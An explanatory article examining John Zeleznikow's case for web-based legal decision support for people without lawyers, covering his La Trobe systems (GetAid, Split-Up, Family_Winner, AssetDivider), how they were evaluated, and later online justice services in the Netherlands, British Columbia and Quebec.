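# John Zeleznikow on web-based legal decision support and access to justice

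## The 2002 argument that web tools can help people without lawyers

John Zeleznikow is an Australian researcher in artificial intelligence and law, a field that builds software to apply legal rules and predict court decisions. He began as a pure mathematician, taught at two American colleges and retrained in computer science in Melbourne in 1985. At La Trobe University, he and a group of students and lawyers built advisory programs for workers' compensation, credit law, divorce and legal aid. In *Reflections on My Journey in Using Information Technology*, Zeleznikow (2019) traces the legal aid work to a La Trobe course attended by Domenico Calabro, director of education at Victoria Legal Aid, which funds legal help for people in the state who cannot afford a lawyer. Calabro saw a use for the software, and the university group built systems for Victoria Legal Aid over the next fifteen years.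 When Zeleznikow published *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning* (2023), he held posts at La Trobe's law school and the University of Granada in Spain.

In *Using Web-based Legal Decision Support Systems to Improve Access to Justice* (2002), Zeleznikow argued that advisory software on the web could help people who go to court without a lawyer. According to the abstract, more and more people have to represent themselves, which causes "havoc in the judicial system" and raises questions of access to justice. Zeleznikow proposed that web-based tools could support these people and help them negotiate, and gave family law and eligibility for legal aid as examples of where the tools could be used. He restated the argument more fully in *Can Artificial Intelligence and Online Dispute Resolution Enhance Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2017), after fifteen years of experience with such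 tools, listing their benefits and estimating how much to expect from them.

A self-represented litigant is a person who handles a legal dispute without a lawyer, by choice or because they cannot afford one. American writers often use the term "pro se litigant", and Australian courts often use "litigant in person". The definition Zeleznikow adopted in 2017 includes anyone trying to resolve any part of a legal problem without a lawyer, even if the dispute never reaches a courtroom. Access to justice means people's practical ability to learn their legal rights and obtain a fair resolution of a dispute.

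### Courts that expect lawyers

Much of the procedure in Australian, English and American courts is designed for parties who have lawyers. The judge stays neutral and relies on the two sides to raise the legal issues and present the evidence. Legal aid covers only some of the people who cannot afford a lawyer. In 2002 an applicant in Victoria had to pass a financial test and then a merits test, in which legal aid staff judged whether the case had a reasonable chance of success in court.

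Zeleznikow takes his account of the problems with people representing themselves from the American researcher Karl Branting. People without lawyers lengthen cases because they do not understand the process, and they are at a disadvantage against an opponent who has a lawyer. The judge must also decide how much help and patience to offer them. Schmitz and Zeleznikow (2021), in *Intelligent Legal Tech to Empower Self-Represented Litigants*, quote Branting on this dilemma: a judge who helps too much is biased, court staff who help too much may be practising law without authority, and too little help can in effect shut the person out of court.

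In *Litigants in person in the Family Court of Australia*, Dewar and colleagues (2000) found high levels of stress and frustration among judicial officers and registry staff, who struggled to be fair to both parties when only one had a lawyer. Many litigants without lawyers did not know what help existed, and some sought no advice at all. In the United States, Zeleznikow cites a 1999 study of one Arizona county in which at least one party had no lawyer in over 88 per cent of family cases, and neither party had one in 52 per cent.

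The 2002 abstract describes people who have no choice but to go without a lawyer. By 2017 Zeleznikow was describing a more varied group. Some people go to court alone because of legal fees and cuts to legal aid, others prefer to run their own case, and a few have taken a good deal of legal advice first. People who have already paid for advice will want different things from a website than people who have never spoken to a lawyer.

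### From a model of the law to a settlement

The argument starts from the claim that a computer can hold legal knowledge in a usable form. Some of that knowledge fits into if-then rules, and Zeleznikow gives the drink-driving law of Victoria as an example. A driver who has held a licence for three years or more loses it if their blood alcohol level is above 0.05 per cent, while a driver who has held one for less than three years loses it for any alcohol. A rule-based system stores such rules, written by people, and applies them to the facts a user types in.

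Much of the law does not work like that. When an Australian judge divides a couple's property after a divorce, no formula fixes the shares; the judge weighs many factors and has wide discretion. In the 1980s Zeleznikow admired a British project that had turned a nationality statute into a logic program, and he believed that robots would replace judges. Discussions with the lawyer Dan Hunter and the American law professor Donald Berman gradually moved him towards legal realism, the view that judges decide partly for reasons that do not appear in their written judgments. Nobody can write such reasons down as rules, but software called a neural network can learn from past decisions how strongly each factor affects the outcome. Zeleznikow's group had built programs in both of the article's fields, Split-Up for property division after divorce and GetAid for legal aid applications.

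In Zeleznikow's argument, putting such a model on a website makes it cheap to consult, because additional users don't take up a lawyer's time. But people without lawyers may still find it hard to use. Zeleznikow cites an Illinois project which found that many of them had trouble just filling in forms, and which concluded that any guided interview for them had to be very simple.

To explain how a person can use the answer, Zeleznikow borrows an idea that the negotiation theorists Roger Fisher and William Ury introduced in 1981, the BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. In a legal dispute, the BATNA is the likely outcome in court. A person who does not know it may accept a deal worse than that outcome or refuse a better one.

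An invented case shows how the forecast is supposed to work. One person sues another over a debt. A court would probably award $6,000, and a hearing would cost each side $1,000. The claimant gains from any settlement above $5,000 and the defendant from any settlement below $7,000, so both gain from a settlement between those amounts. But if the claimant expects to win $9,000 and the defendant expects to lose only $3,000, the claimant will hold out for more than $8,000, the defendant will not go above $4,000, and they will end up in court. A forecast of $6,000 makes a settlement possible again, provided that both sides see it and believe it.

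In *Don’t fear robojustice. Algorithms could help more people access legal advice* (Route Fifty, 2017), Zeleznikow wrote that advice on the likely outcome also helps people who go to court without lawyers form reasonable expectations and make acceptable arguments.

All of this concerns decision support, which Zeleznikow distinguishes sharply from decision making. A legal decision support system informs a person's legal decision but does not make it, while a decision-making tool automates the process and leaves the user with little to do. The user of a web tool is usually the litigant, who has to choose whether to apply, sue, settle or give up; the judge's role does not change. The distinction is easier to maintain when the user is a lawyer, who can notice when a forecast has missed something. A person with no legal training and no second opinion may simply follow the forecast, in which case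 the software has come close to making the decision.

### Four benefits, and who receives them

In his 2017 restatement, Zeleznikow lists four benefits of legal decision support systems predicted in the 2002 article. The first is consistency. A program that copies how decision-makers reach results gives the same answer to the same facts, and people who rely on it gradually come to follow the same practice, even if that practice is bad. The second is transparency. A program that shows how decisions are made helps the public understand that area of law, and people who understand decisions criticise judges less. Zeleznikow notes that hostility to the Family Court in Australia had led to the deaths of judges and attacks on courtrooms, and that the court's judges believed better public understanding would reduce conflict.

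The third benefit is efficiency for courts and law firms, whose staff can leave routine assessment to the program. The fourth is support for settling disputes. The program helps users understand their BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), and knowing the likely outcome of a trial gives them a reason to avoid its cost and emotional strain. Only this fourth benefit mainly concerns the litigant's own choices. The other three help people without lawyers indirectly, by improving courts and legal services or by informing the public.

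That fits Zeleznikow's later account of the article. In 2017 he wrote that he had not claimed a drastic effect on access to justice. He had expected the systems to make community legal centres, which are non-profits that give free advice, more efficient and able to give more advice. He was recalling his aims after Victoria Legal Aid had discarded GetAid. The 2002 abstract is a little bolder. It refers to "important support for unrepresented litigants" and does not mention legal centres.

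The two statements require different evidence. Litigants can use a program directly, entering their facts on a website at home and acting on the result. Branting built a system of this kind with the Idaho Supreme Court for people seeking protection orders. It answered applicants' questions about whether they met the legal requirements and, if they did, helped them draft the application. Alternatively, an adviser at a legal centre can run the program and explain the result to the client. The centre can measure its gain by counting the clients it advises in a week. Counting visits to a website shows little about whether it helped litigants at home, which depends on whether they understood the forecast, whether it fitted their case and whether they did better for having it. An adviser can also catch a mistaken entry or a strange result. So a program that speeds up an adviser's work may still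 be confusing, useless or harmful to litigants who use it alone.

### Do people without lawyers cause havoc?

Faulks, an Australian judge, writes in *Self-represented litigants* that judges tend to couple the term "self-represented litigant" with an expletive. In a 2010 American Bar Association survey, about 1,200 state trial judges answered that such litigants generally represent themselves poorly and burden the courts.

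Greacen (2014), in *Self‐Represented Litigants, The Courts, and the Legal Profession*, rejects much of this. He concludes that in American family courts, cases involving self-represented litigants take far less court and judicial time and money than cases in which both sides have lawyers. He adds that most of these litigants have no alternative, and that they can obtain fair outcomes if the court makes suitable allowances for them.

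In 2017, Zeleznikow lists Greacen's findings and, a page later, describes self-represented litigants as a growing burden on judges and the whole legal process. He does not reconcile the two, but both may be true. Two lawyers can file motions, call experts and contest every item of property, all of which takes court time. A litigant without a lawyer may exhaust the judge in a single afternoon and still use fewer hours over the whole case. Greacen's comparison is also limited because couples who hire lawyers probably have more property and more to fight about, so it does not show how much court time the same couple would have used with lawyers. Better data are hard to get. A Washington Courts report that tried to test the usual complaints against caseload figures described the task as ranging "from difficult to impossible".

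"Havoc" therefore seems too strong a word for the effect on the courts' total workload, though it is fair for the strain on judges and staff. The case for web tools depends on the disadvantage that litigants face without lawyers, not on havoc in the courts. Zeleznikow cites American randomised trials of legal representation that found mixed evidence of this disadvantage, with results that depended heavily on the type of court.

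If cases without lawyers already use less court time, software has less of it to save, but the saving could still be meaningful. In Greacen Associates' *San Joaquin Valley Benefit/Cost Data Gathering Experiment* (2009), courts that helped self-represented people resolve their cases at the first appearance spent about 45 cents on the service for every dollar they saved in later hearings. The figure fell to 14 cents when the savings included litigants' own costs of attending those hearings. These were court self-help services, so the result supports helping litigants directly but doesn't show whether a website would do as well.

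### Self-representation and legal aid in Australia now

The Federal Court of Australia assigned judges 861 proceedings brought by self-represented people in the 2025–26 financial year, up from 477 the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The court's figures do not link the rise to artificial intelligence. Lawyers Weekly's *Federal Court to review self-represented litigants* reported an earlier rise of almost 65 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If the two counts cover the same thing, the number has roughly tripled in two years.

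The number of employment proceedings started by litigants in person in the Federal Court of Australia rose by more than half between 2023–24 and 2024–25, but their share rose only slightly because more people were suing in general. The court's *Response to FOI Request* shows that litigants in person started 26 of 207 such proceedings (about 12.6 per cent) in the first year and 40 of 294 (about 13.6 per cent) in the second. The reasons people appear without lawyers are still unclear. The court has kept digital records since 2014 but has had trouble analysing them accurately. Lawyers Weekly's *Federal Court wants to know what drives unrepresented litigants* describes a partnership that opens these records to researchers at the University of New South Wales.

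Most divorce cases go to a different court, the Federal Circuit and Family Court, so these numbers are weak evidence about Zeleznikow's main example. A national rate would not mean much either. A 2012 estimate that he cites ranged from 17 to 93 per cent of parties across the federal courts and tribunals, depending on the type of case and how informal the hearings were.

Balmer and McDonald (2025) report in *Access to just this?* that only 8 per cent of Australian households meet the income and asset tests for legal aid, and that nearly 40 per cent of Australians who live in poverty do not qualify. Those who do qualify may get limited help. National Legal Aid, the umbrella body for the country's legal aid commissions, has pointed to an official review's concern that funding has not kept up with the extra procedural steps in the family courts. The 92 per cent of households that fail the tests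 would need a tool that advises on the dispute itself, because a program that checks eligibility for legal aid can do little more than spare them a wasted application.

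## How the example systems worked and how experts judged them

GetAid predicted whether an application for legal aid would succeed, and Split-Up predicted how a judge would divide a couple's property. Two later programs, Family_Winner and AssetDivider, helped separating couples decide who should keep what. Zeleznikow and his colleagues built all four with advice from practising lawyers, and most of the testers were lawyers or other professionals.

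### GetAid and the merits test

At Victoria Legal Aid, grants officers with long experience of the Victorian courts applied the merits test to applicants who had passed the financial test. Zeleznikow writes that assessing applications took 60 per cent of its operating budget and provided no services to clients. He repeated the figure in 2019 but cited no accounts for it either time. The figure is easier to believe if "operating budget" excludes the fees paid to lawyers for running cases, but he does not define the term.

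GetAid used two methods. The first was a set of decision trees representing the statutory guidelines for applicants due to appear in a Magistrates' Court, which hears less serious charges. A decision tree starts with one question, and each answer leads to another question or to a result, so a programmer can turn every path into an if-then rule.

The experts could not easily draw a tree of this kind for an applicant's chance of acquittal. The developers instead used a model from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who proposed in 1958 that arguments in every field have the same parts. A Toulmin argument has a claim and data that support it. The warrant is the reason the data support the claim, and the backing is the authority for the warrant, which in law is usually a statute or an earlier case. The claim of one argument can serve as data for another, so a developer can link many small arguments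 into a tree.

Zeleznikow (2005), in *Using Toulmin Argumentation to develop an Online Dispute Resolution Environment*, sets out GetAid's tree of eight arguments. The final claim is that the applicant has, or does not have, reasonable prospects of acquittal on the main charge. It depends on three things:

- the strength of the Crown (prosecution) case, on a five-step scale from weak to overwhelming;
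- the client's instructions to the lawyer, which may be a full admission, a partial admission, a complete denial, a positive defence or no instructions at all;
- the likelihood that the court will exclude crucial Crown evidence, on a four-step scale from "not likely" to "very likely".

These answers alone can combine in 100 ways, and two of them depend on further arguments. The strength of the Crown case depends on the evidence for the key elements of the charge and on the circumstantial evidence. The likelihood of exclusion depends on whether the police obtained evidence illegally and whether the evidence would unduly prejudice the accused. To assess illegality, the user considers unauthorised illegal activity by the police, an admission made under duress, and a failure to tell the accused about the right to silence. For each, the user selects direct evidence, compelling indirect evidence,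 some indirect evidence or no evidence.

Suppose an applicant denies the charge and says she confessed only because an officer threatened her. If a recording supports her, the user selects direct evidence of duress. The recording makes the court more likely to exclude the confession, which improves her prospects if the prosecution has little other evidence.

A solicitor who has read the police file can answer such questions, but an applicant on her own would struggle to say whether the exclusion of evidence is "arguable" or how strong the circumstantial case against her is. This fits Zeleznikow's description of GetAid as advice for solicitors and their clients. GetAid copied the reasoning of grants officers, who were predicting what a court would do, so a favourable result meant that legal aid was likely to accept the case, not that the applicant was likely to be acquitted.

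### Split-Up and the division of property

In November 1991 Judge Graham of the Family Court in Melbourne asked the La Trobe group for a program on dividing property after divorce. Zeleznikow and Andrew Stranieri, who had joined the group as a computer science student, recall in *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system* that they were reluctant at first because the Family Law Act 1975 seemed to leave too much to the judge. They left out decisions about children's welfare because neither parliament nor the courts had clearly defined a child's interests. Their first version used only rules and gave reasonably accurate answers, but it took no account of judicial discretion.

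A judge first works out which assets the court can divide, known as the common pool, then sets each person's percentage, and finally makes an order that puts the percentages into effect. Split-Up covered the first two steps and needed only rules for the first. The developers began by interviewing Renata Alexander, a lawyer with more than twenty years at legal aid, and turning the interviews into if-then rules, but this was slow. They then encouraged her to draw her side of a conversation with an imaginary client as a diagram. In thirteen one-hour sessions she produced 51 diagrams containing 230 points.

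The percentage was harder, because judges have so much discretion that two of them can lawfully reach different results on the same facts. Zeleznikow later called such tasks "bounded" but "undefined", meaning that lawyers know which factors count but have no rule for combining them. He considers machine learning well suited to these tasks, especially when the decision-maker has a range of outcomes to choose from. Judges dividing property have about 13 in practice, so a forecast can be slightly wrong and still be useful, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no decision such as refugee status.

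Family law experts helped the developers identify 94 variables that might affect the percentage, including each person's earnings, the length of the marriage and the care arrangements for children. To train a neural network to learn the weights, the developers started with 400 unreported judgments, which are ordinary decisions that set no precedent. They rejected many because the judge had also decided custody, which left 103 cases that were only about property. Two people extracted the facts by hand, and at random intervals both worked on the same case so the developers could compare their readings. According to Zeleznikow, the Family Court did not allow the group to take any data out of its registry.

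A single network with 94 variables would have needed many tens of thousands of cases, by the usual rule of thumb. Many variables would also have been blank, since a childless couple has no values for variables about children. The variables also overlapped, so the network could not have treated them as separate influences.

The developers therefore divided the problem into 35 Toulmin arguments, each with only a few items of data. They used neural networks to work out the claims in 20 of the arguments and heuristics, or rules of thumb supplied by experts, in the other 15. (The 1997 technical paper by Zeleznikow and Stranieri has slightly different counts, with 99 factors and 21 networks.) The argument at the top of the tree had three items of data: the husband's past contributions compared with the wife's, his future needs compared with hers, and the wealth of the marriage.

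If each of the three items has five levels, they can combine in 125 ways, and 103 cases can cover a fair number of the common ones. With a single network handling 94 factors, there would be about 2 × 10²⁸ combinations even if each factor were only a yes or a no, and 103 cases would cover almost none of them.

The saving came from the experts, who used their knowledge of family law to decide which factors belonged in which argument. The networks learned weights only within that structure. If judges were influenced by something the experts had left out, or by a connection between two distant branches of the tree, training would not have revealed it.

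The small arguments also made the program easier to update. In 2003 the developers and experts from Victoria Legal Aid revised the tree because judges had begun to treat domestic abuse as a negative financial contribution to the marriage. They also made changes for spousal maintenance and superannuation (retirement savings). With money and advice from Victoria Legal Aid, the group put a version of Split-Up on the web to inform divorcing people of their rights and help them start negotiating.

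A newspaper stunt in 1996 showed how Split-Up could mislead. London's *Daily Telegraph* asked Zeleznikow to forecast the outcome of Prince Charles and Princess Diana's divorce. He objected that the couple did not live in Australia, that their marriage was unusual and that nobody knew what they owned, but he agreed for the sake of publicity and used the journalists' estimates. The program classified Diana as a single mother who had lost her job and suggested giving her 70 per cent. A member of the public with an unusual case might not know, as Zeleznikow did, why to distrust such a figure.

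### Reasons produced after the forecast

A neural network gives a result without a reason, and Zeleznikow and Stranieri thought lawyers were unlikely to accept a forecast without one, so they stored the reasons separately in the Toulmin arguments. In one of their examples, the data are that the husband has contributed much more than the wife, that the two have similar future needs and that the marriage is of average wealth. The claim is that he will probably receive 65 per cent. The warrant is that courts reward past contributions and take significant future needs into account, and the backing is a section of the Family Law Act and an earlier case.

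The program calculates the percentage first. If the user questions it, the program displays the data behind it. A user who doubts one of those items, such as the husband's larger contribution, can open the argument that produced it and see his direct, indirect and homemaking contributions. If the user accepts the data but not the reasoning, the program shows the warrant and then the backing. This works the same way whether a network or a rule produced the claim.

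The developers defended the separation by appealing to legal realism, which holds that judges, too, may reach a decision first and find the legal justification afterwards. Zeleznikow and Stranieri call the program's explanation a "rationalisation".

Such an explanation gives a litigant a good start in preparing to negotiate, because it identifies the facts that matter and the law that makes them matter. But it cannot explain the size of the share, since the same warrant would appear if the forecast were 55 per cent instead of 65. The developers also left out two parts of Toulmin's scheme: the modality, which expresses how certain a claim is, and the rebuttal, which states the exceptions. People with unusual cases would have had the most use for the exceptions. Zeleznikow acknowledged that both parts were important in legal argument but said they were too difficult to program to be worth including.

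### One couple, three forecasts

In a published example of a couple in dispute, Split-Up produced one forecast from the wife's account of the facts, another from the husband's, and a third from the husband's account with one change, that the wife has primary care of the children. The last column below applies the forecasts to an invented pool of A$500,000.

| Facts the court accepts | Wife's share | Husband's share | Husband's amount (invented pool) |
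|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The wife's account | 65% | 35% | A$175,000 |
| The husband's account | 42% | 58% | A$290,000 |
| The husband's account, but the wife has primary care | 60% | 40% | A$200,000 |

Care of the children explains 18 of the 23 percentage points of difference between the two accounts. Zeleznikow concludes that a husband who is unlikely to win on care would be wise to accept 40 per cent and avoid the legal fees and continuing conflict.

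Whether the husband should settle depends on what probability "unlikely" means. Suppose that going to court would cost him an extra A$40,000, also an invented figure, and that the court would accept the rest of his account. If he settles for 40 per cent, he has A$200,000. If he goes to court, he has A$250,000 after costs if he wins on care and A$160,000 if he loses. Compared with settling, he would gain A$50,000 by winning and lose A$40,000 by losing, so on average he benefits from refusing the offer only if his chance of winning on care is above 40/90, or about 44 per cent. If losing on care meant that the court accepted the wife's whole account, he would need a chance of about 57 per cent.

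The husband's BATNA therefore depends not only on Split-Up's percentages but also on what a trial would cost and how likely the court is to believe him. Users could enter different versions of the facts and see how Split-Up forecast the division for each, but it did not estimate which version a judge would accept. A husband without a lawyer would have to guess, and people in the middle of a divorce are probably too confident in their own side.

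The couple in the example are fighting over care, but the program learned from cases in which care was not before the judge, because the developers had rejected judgments in which the court also decided custody. The forecast also makes primary care worth A$90,000 to the husband in this invented case, which could tempt a parent to contest it for the money.

### Family_Winner and AssetDivider

After a percentage split is set, the two people must still decide who gets each item, such as the house. Zeleznikow and his colleague Emilia Bellucci built Family_Winner to help with this, adapting a method from game theory called Adjusted Winner. Each person distributes 100 points among the items in dispute, which forces them to set priorities, and the program gives each item to the person who rated it higher. After each allocation, it adjusts the ratings of the remaining items to reflect what each person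 has won or lost.

When Bellucci and Zeleznikow showed Family_Winner to solicitors and mediators, both groups were very impressed with the compromises it suggested. Their one major concern was that it ignored justice. The program satisfied the parents' wishes as far as it could, while Australian family law puts the children's needs first. It also did not account for what a court would have awarded either parent, so a parent who gave money a low priority could receive very little.

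AssetDivider added legal limits. The couple enter their ratings as before, along with an agreed dollar value for each item and the percentage of the pool that each person is likely to receive. The program offers an item to whoever rated it higher, then checks whether it would take that person over their share. If it would, the item goes back into negotiation. Otherwise, the person keeps it, and the program adjusts the other person's remaining ratings to compensate. At the end, one person can pay the other to make up any difference.

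Zeleznikow mentions that a record collection can matter a great deal to its owner but be worth little money. In an invented case, a couple have a house worth A$275,000, savings of A$200,000 and records worth A$25,000. The wife gives the records 50 points, the house 40 and the savings 10. The husband gives the house 55, the savings 40 and the records 5. On these ratings, leaving aside the later adjustments, the husband gets the house and the savings, and the wife gets the records, which are 5 per cent of the pool's value. If AssetDivider starts from a split of 60 per cent to the wife and 40 to the husband, he can keep the savings but not the house. The house goes back into negotiation, and if the wife takes it, each of them has exactly the expected share.

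The change addressed part of the objection. AssetDivider protects each person's share of the money, but the division is only as fair as the percentage someone enters. In Zeleznikow's account, mediators provide that percentage, and a forecast like Split-Up's could inform it. The system accounts for the children's needs only if the percentage already reflects them.

### What the tests measured

The developers used five-fold cross-validation to test Split-Up's networks against judges' decisions. They divided the examples into five groups, trained a network on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been used for testing. They measured each error by how many places the network's answer was from the correct one on the scale of possible answers. They stopped training once no more than 3 per cent of answers were wrong by three places or more, because further training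 might have fitted the network too closely to the training examples. This standard applied to individual networks, and an error low in the tree could still affect the forecast at the top.

Zeleznikow and Stranieri regarded a difference of five percentage points from the judge's division as minor, which is reasonable for a researcher modelling judicial discretion. But five per cent of the couple's A$500,000 is A$25,000, and that difference can change the husband's decision. If the correct figure for his full account were 53 per cent instead of 58, he would need a 62 per cent chance of winning on care, not 44, to justify going to court.

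Judges, court registrars, mediators, counsellors and family lawyers also tried the program. Zeleznikow and Stranieri report that these users were impressed, and that most particularly valued the hierarchy of factors as a guide to deciding systematically. Human experts had drawn up this hierarchy, and a litigant could learn from it on paper. The developers also compared Split-Up's predictions with those of a group of lawyers and considered the results favourable. In his 2019 retrospective, Zeleznikow says only that the program "performed favourably on evaluation" despite the small number of cases, and gives no rate of agreement. Such a rate would be most informative if compared with how often the lawyers agreed with one another, since even judges differ on the same facts.

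Zeleznikow reports that experts at Victoria Legal Aid tested GetAid, but does not say how many took part or how often they agreed with it. The developers had planned a broader evaluation that would cover users' confidence in the system and its effect on its surroundings as well as its accuracy. The experts were well placed to say whether GetAid reasoned as grants officers did, but only the results of the cases could show whether the officers were right about how courts would decide.

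Expert agreement can still show that a program includes the factors practitioners consider and gives answers they find plausible, and expert criticism can expose a serious omission, as it did with Family_Winner. But experts know how to describe a case in legal terms before they enter it. A woman who gave up work to raise children may not know how to rate her "indirect contribution", and if she rates it too low, even an accurate program will give her a poor forecast. To test for this, evaluators would need to give the program to people without legal training, compare their entries with a lawyer's, ask them to explain the forecast in their own words, and find out whether they settled on better terms than similar people who had not used it.

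## What happened when such tools were offered to the public

According to Zeleznikow, GetAid never reached the applicants it was supposed to advise. His group developed it alongside a system for lodging legal aid applications over the web and expected applicants to start using it in mid-2003. Instead, he reports, Victoria Legal Aid used the program in house for five years and then discarded it. He does not explain either decision or give figures for the staff time the program saved.

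In their 2021 article, Schmitz and Zeleznikow write instead that GetAid advised clients about their eligibility and saved the organisation money. The two accounts could both be true if staff ran the program and passed the results on to applicants. But Schmitz and Zeleznikow cite an article they date to 2002, before clients were due to start using GetAid, so it cannot be evidence of what happened afterwards. Five years of in-house use does suggest that staff found the program worth having. That supports the modest aim Zeleznikow later recalled, of making legal services more efficient, but it is little evidence of whether people can use such tools at home.

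Split-Up went on the web, but Schmitz and Zeleznikow note that it was no longer online by 2021, and they do not say how many people used it. By 2003, when the program needed revising to reflect changes in family law, the La Trobe laboratory had closed. Zeleznikow had left for Edinburgh and Stranieri for Ballarat, where Stranieri set up a company, JUSTSYS, to develop the software further. The group had already abandoned a system it built to advise on workers' compensation, after the Victorian government fell in October 1992 and its successor rewrote the rules.

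Zeleznikow quotes the researchers Uri Schild and Ruth Kannai, who built several programs to support sentencing decisions. Judges, lawyers and police received all of them favourably, but Schild and Kannai reported in 2009 that none was in use.

Zeleznikow also describes an online mediation service, built by other people, that very few people used. It was designed to reproduce what mediators did in person for separating couples at Australia's 65 Family Relationship Centres. Couples could see each other by video, share documents and use a whiteboard. Before the launch, the organisers trained the staff and checked that mediators and sites were ready. The online service had no delays, while the centres had long ones. Zeleznikow attributes the low use to the designers, who he says gave little thought to when and where people would use the service. His explanation is plausible, but he gives no figures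 and cites no interviews with couples who stayed away. They may have wanted to be in a room with a mediator, or they may never have heard of the service.

### Rechtwijzer and Justice42

The Dutch Legal Aid Board developed Rechtwijzer, whose name means roughly "roadmap to justice", with HiiL, a legal innovation institute in The Hague. According to Stanford Law School, the first version asked people a series of questions and directed them to legal options and services. The second version handled a whole divorce.

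HiiL's *Rechtwijzer 2.0* (2018) sets out the steps. One partner answers questions about the family's situation and suggests arrangements that might suit both. The other can answer the same questions before seeing those suggestions, which is meant to stop the two from simply reacting to each other's demands. The platform then shows where they agree. They work through the remaining issues one at a time, using chat and a child support calculator. If they get stuck, either can call in a mediator, and later an adjudicator, without the other's consent. A lawyer reviews the finished agreement before it goes to court.

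HiiL wanted to solve what it calls the "submission problem": people in a dispute tend to reject any procedure the other side proposes. Either partner could call in a mediator, which helps with this, but both still had to accept the platform's terms first. The feature was therefore probably most useful to couples who were already willing to cooperate.

A couple paid €100 for access to Rechtwijzer and another €360 if they wanted a mediator. By comparison, HiiL puts the legal costs of a Dutch divorce at €2,500 to €3,000 or more. The developers hoped that fees would cover the cost of the service, but the fees fell short, and the partners closed it in 2017. Some of the team then founded Justice42, which offers a similar service only in the Netherlands. Its case managers are more involved than Rechtwijzer's were, and couples can get help offline as well as online, apparently because the team had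 concluded that a website alone was not enough.

HiiL shares its evidence on the use of the first version only "on demand". For the second, it was considering whether to track satisfaction at each stage and the solutions couples chose most often. Neither measure would show whether couples got fairer or more lasting agreements than they would have reached with lawyers. HiiL cites encouraging research on other services, including a University of Leuven study in which 75 per cent of online mediations ended in a resolution.

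Schmitz and Zeleznikow state that Rechtwijzer was "based upon" Split-Up, citing another article by Zeleznikow. HiiL's account does not support this. It traces the design to mediation practice and research on conflict, and neither its text nor its bibliography mentions Split-Up or Zeleznikow. Split-Up forecast the share a judge would award, while Rechtwijzer steered couples away from claims and counterclaims and towards arrangements that had worked for others. Schmitz and Zeleznikow also class Rechtwijzer with systems that use rules and past cases, whereas Split-Up was novel for its use of machine learning. The Dutch developers may have known of Split-Up, but Rechtwijzer's history does not show how well Split-Up's method works.

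### British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

In 2016, the Canadian province of British Columbia opened the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online service that is part of its justice system. The tribunal handles small claims of up to C$5,000, condominium disputes, some vehicle accident claims and, since 2024, claims about intimate images shared without consent.

A user starts with the Solution Explorer, a free rule-based program that asks simple questions, explains the user's rights and options, and offers tools such as letter templates. To create it, staff asked volunteer lawyers about the most common problems in their fields and turned the answers into decision trees. They update it every three months. For most types of dispute, a user who makes a claim can then negotiate online with the other side. If that fails, a case manager tries to help them agree, and as a last resort a tribunal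 member makes a decision that the courts can enforce.

According to HiiL's *Case study on British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022), the tribunal charges C$125 to file a case and another C$100 if the case needs a decision, with a waiver for people on low incomes. The study puts the tribunal's budget at C$15 million a year and its caseload at about 5,000 resolved cases, which works out to roughly C$3,000 a case. Public money therefore pays for most of the service, whereas Rechtwijzer's developers had hoped to fund theirs mainly from fees.

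The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) records both growing use and growing delays.

| Year to March | Solution Explorer uses | New claims | Claims closed | Claims open at year end | Average days to close |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 30,453 | 7,260 | 4,755 | 4,447 | 150 |
| 2024 | 34,465 | 7,815 | 6,126 | 6,166 | 208 |
| 2025 | 35,146 | 8,806 | 6,928 | 8,044 | 277 |

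The median for small claims was 57 days in HiiL's case study but 198 days by 2024–25. The Civil Resolution Tribunal blames rising demand and limited provincial funding. A strike then made matters worse, and the tribunal's *CRT Key Statistics October 2025* (2025) puts that month's closures about 55 per cent below normal. The tribunal's monthly figures, published in mid-2026, add up to about 9,900 open claims.

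The annual report states that only 25 per cent of Solution Explorer uses led to a claim, and suggests that many people therefore resolved their disputes independently. The percentage matches the year's new claims divided by the year's uses. But people use the tool anonymously, so nobody knows what happened after the other three-quarters of uses. Some users may have sent a letter and been paid. Others may have given up, found that they had no case or used the tool again. For access to justice, it matters whether the people who gave up had good claims.

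The figures for closed claims are also ambiguous. In 2024–25, 54 per cent ended by consent or withdrawal. The monthly figures from mid-2026 count the two separately, and show 232 withdrawals and only 22 recorded agreements among small claims. The tribunal points out that many people withdraw because they have settled, but a claimant may also withdraw because they are tired of waiting. Another 190 of the 548 small claims closed that month ended in a default or non-compliance decision. Most such decisions in 2024–25 were defaults, which usually favour the claimant but resolve the dispute without the other side ever having responded.

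The Civil Resolution Tribunal reports high satisfaction with everything except speed. Its annual survey figures come from 487 responses to about 11,000 invitations, a response rate of 4 per cent, and its *Participant Survey* (2026) for August had 28 responses. The invitations go to people involved in claims, so the survey misses anyone who stopped after the Solution Explorer. HiiL's case study takes its satisfaction figure from the tribunal's own survey, so it is not an independent check.

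### JusticeBot and amica

Like Zeleznikow's programs, JusticeBot began at a university, but a tribunal helped it reach the public. The Cyberjustice Laboratory at the Université de Montréal launched it in July 2021 with Quebec's housing tribunal, which provided past decisions and let the researchers reuse legal information from its website.

Westermann and Benyekhlef (2023) explain how JusticeBot works. A landlord or tenant chooses a problem from a list and answers questions about it. Where an answer depends on a vague legal term, the program shows how judges have applied that term. For example, a landlord can terminate a lease if a tenant is "frequently" late with the rent and this causes serious harm. The landlord might read that seven late payments in twelve months counted as frequent in one case, while two in three months did not in another. At the end, the user sees the relevant law,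 the outcomes of similar cases and some possible next steps.

JusticeBot leaves users to compare their situation with past cases instead of forecasting the result of their case, because the researchers had found such forecasts difficult in earlier work on housing disputes. This avoids giving people a percentage they may trust too much, but it takes more effort, and users who misjudge their situation may get the wrong information.

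People used JusticeBot more than 20,000 times between its launch and May 2023, or over 900 times a month. Demand for help was much larger, with the housing tribunal receiving almost 64,000 claims and 930,000 phone calls in 2021–22. Almost 90 per cent of JusticeBot's users came from the tribunal's website. Over a 60-day period, 52 per cent of tenants and the same share of landlords chose "Other" from the list of problems, because either JusticeBot did not cover their problem or they could not find it. Westermann and Benyekhlef reply that these people lost only about 30 seconds on average, and that thousands of them described their problem, which helps the team decide what to add. That is a reasonable defence of an early version, but about half of the recorded uses probably ended without advice on the user's problem.

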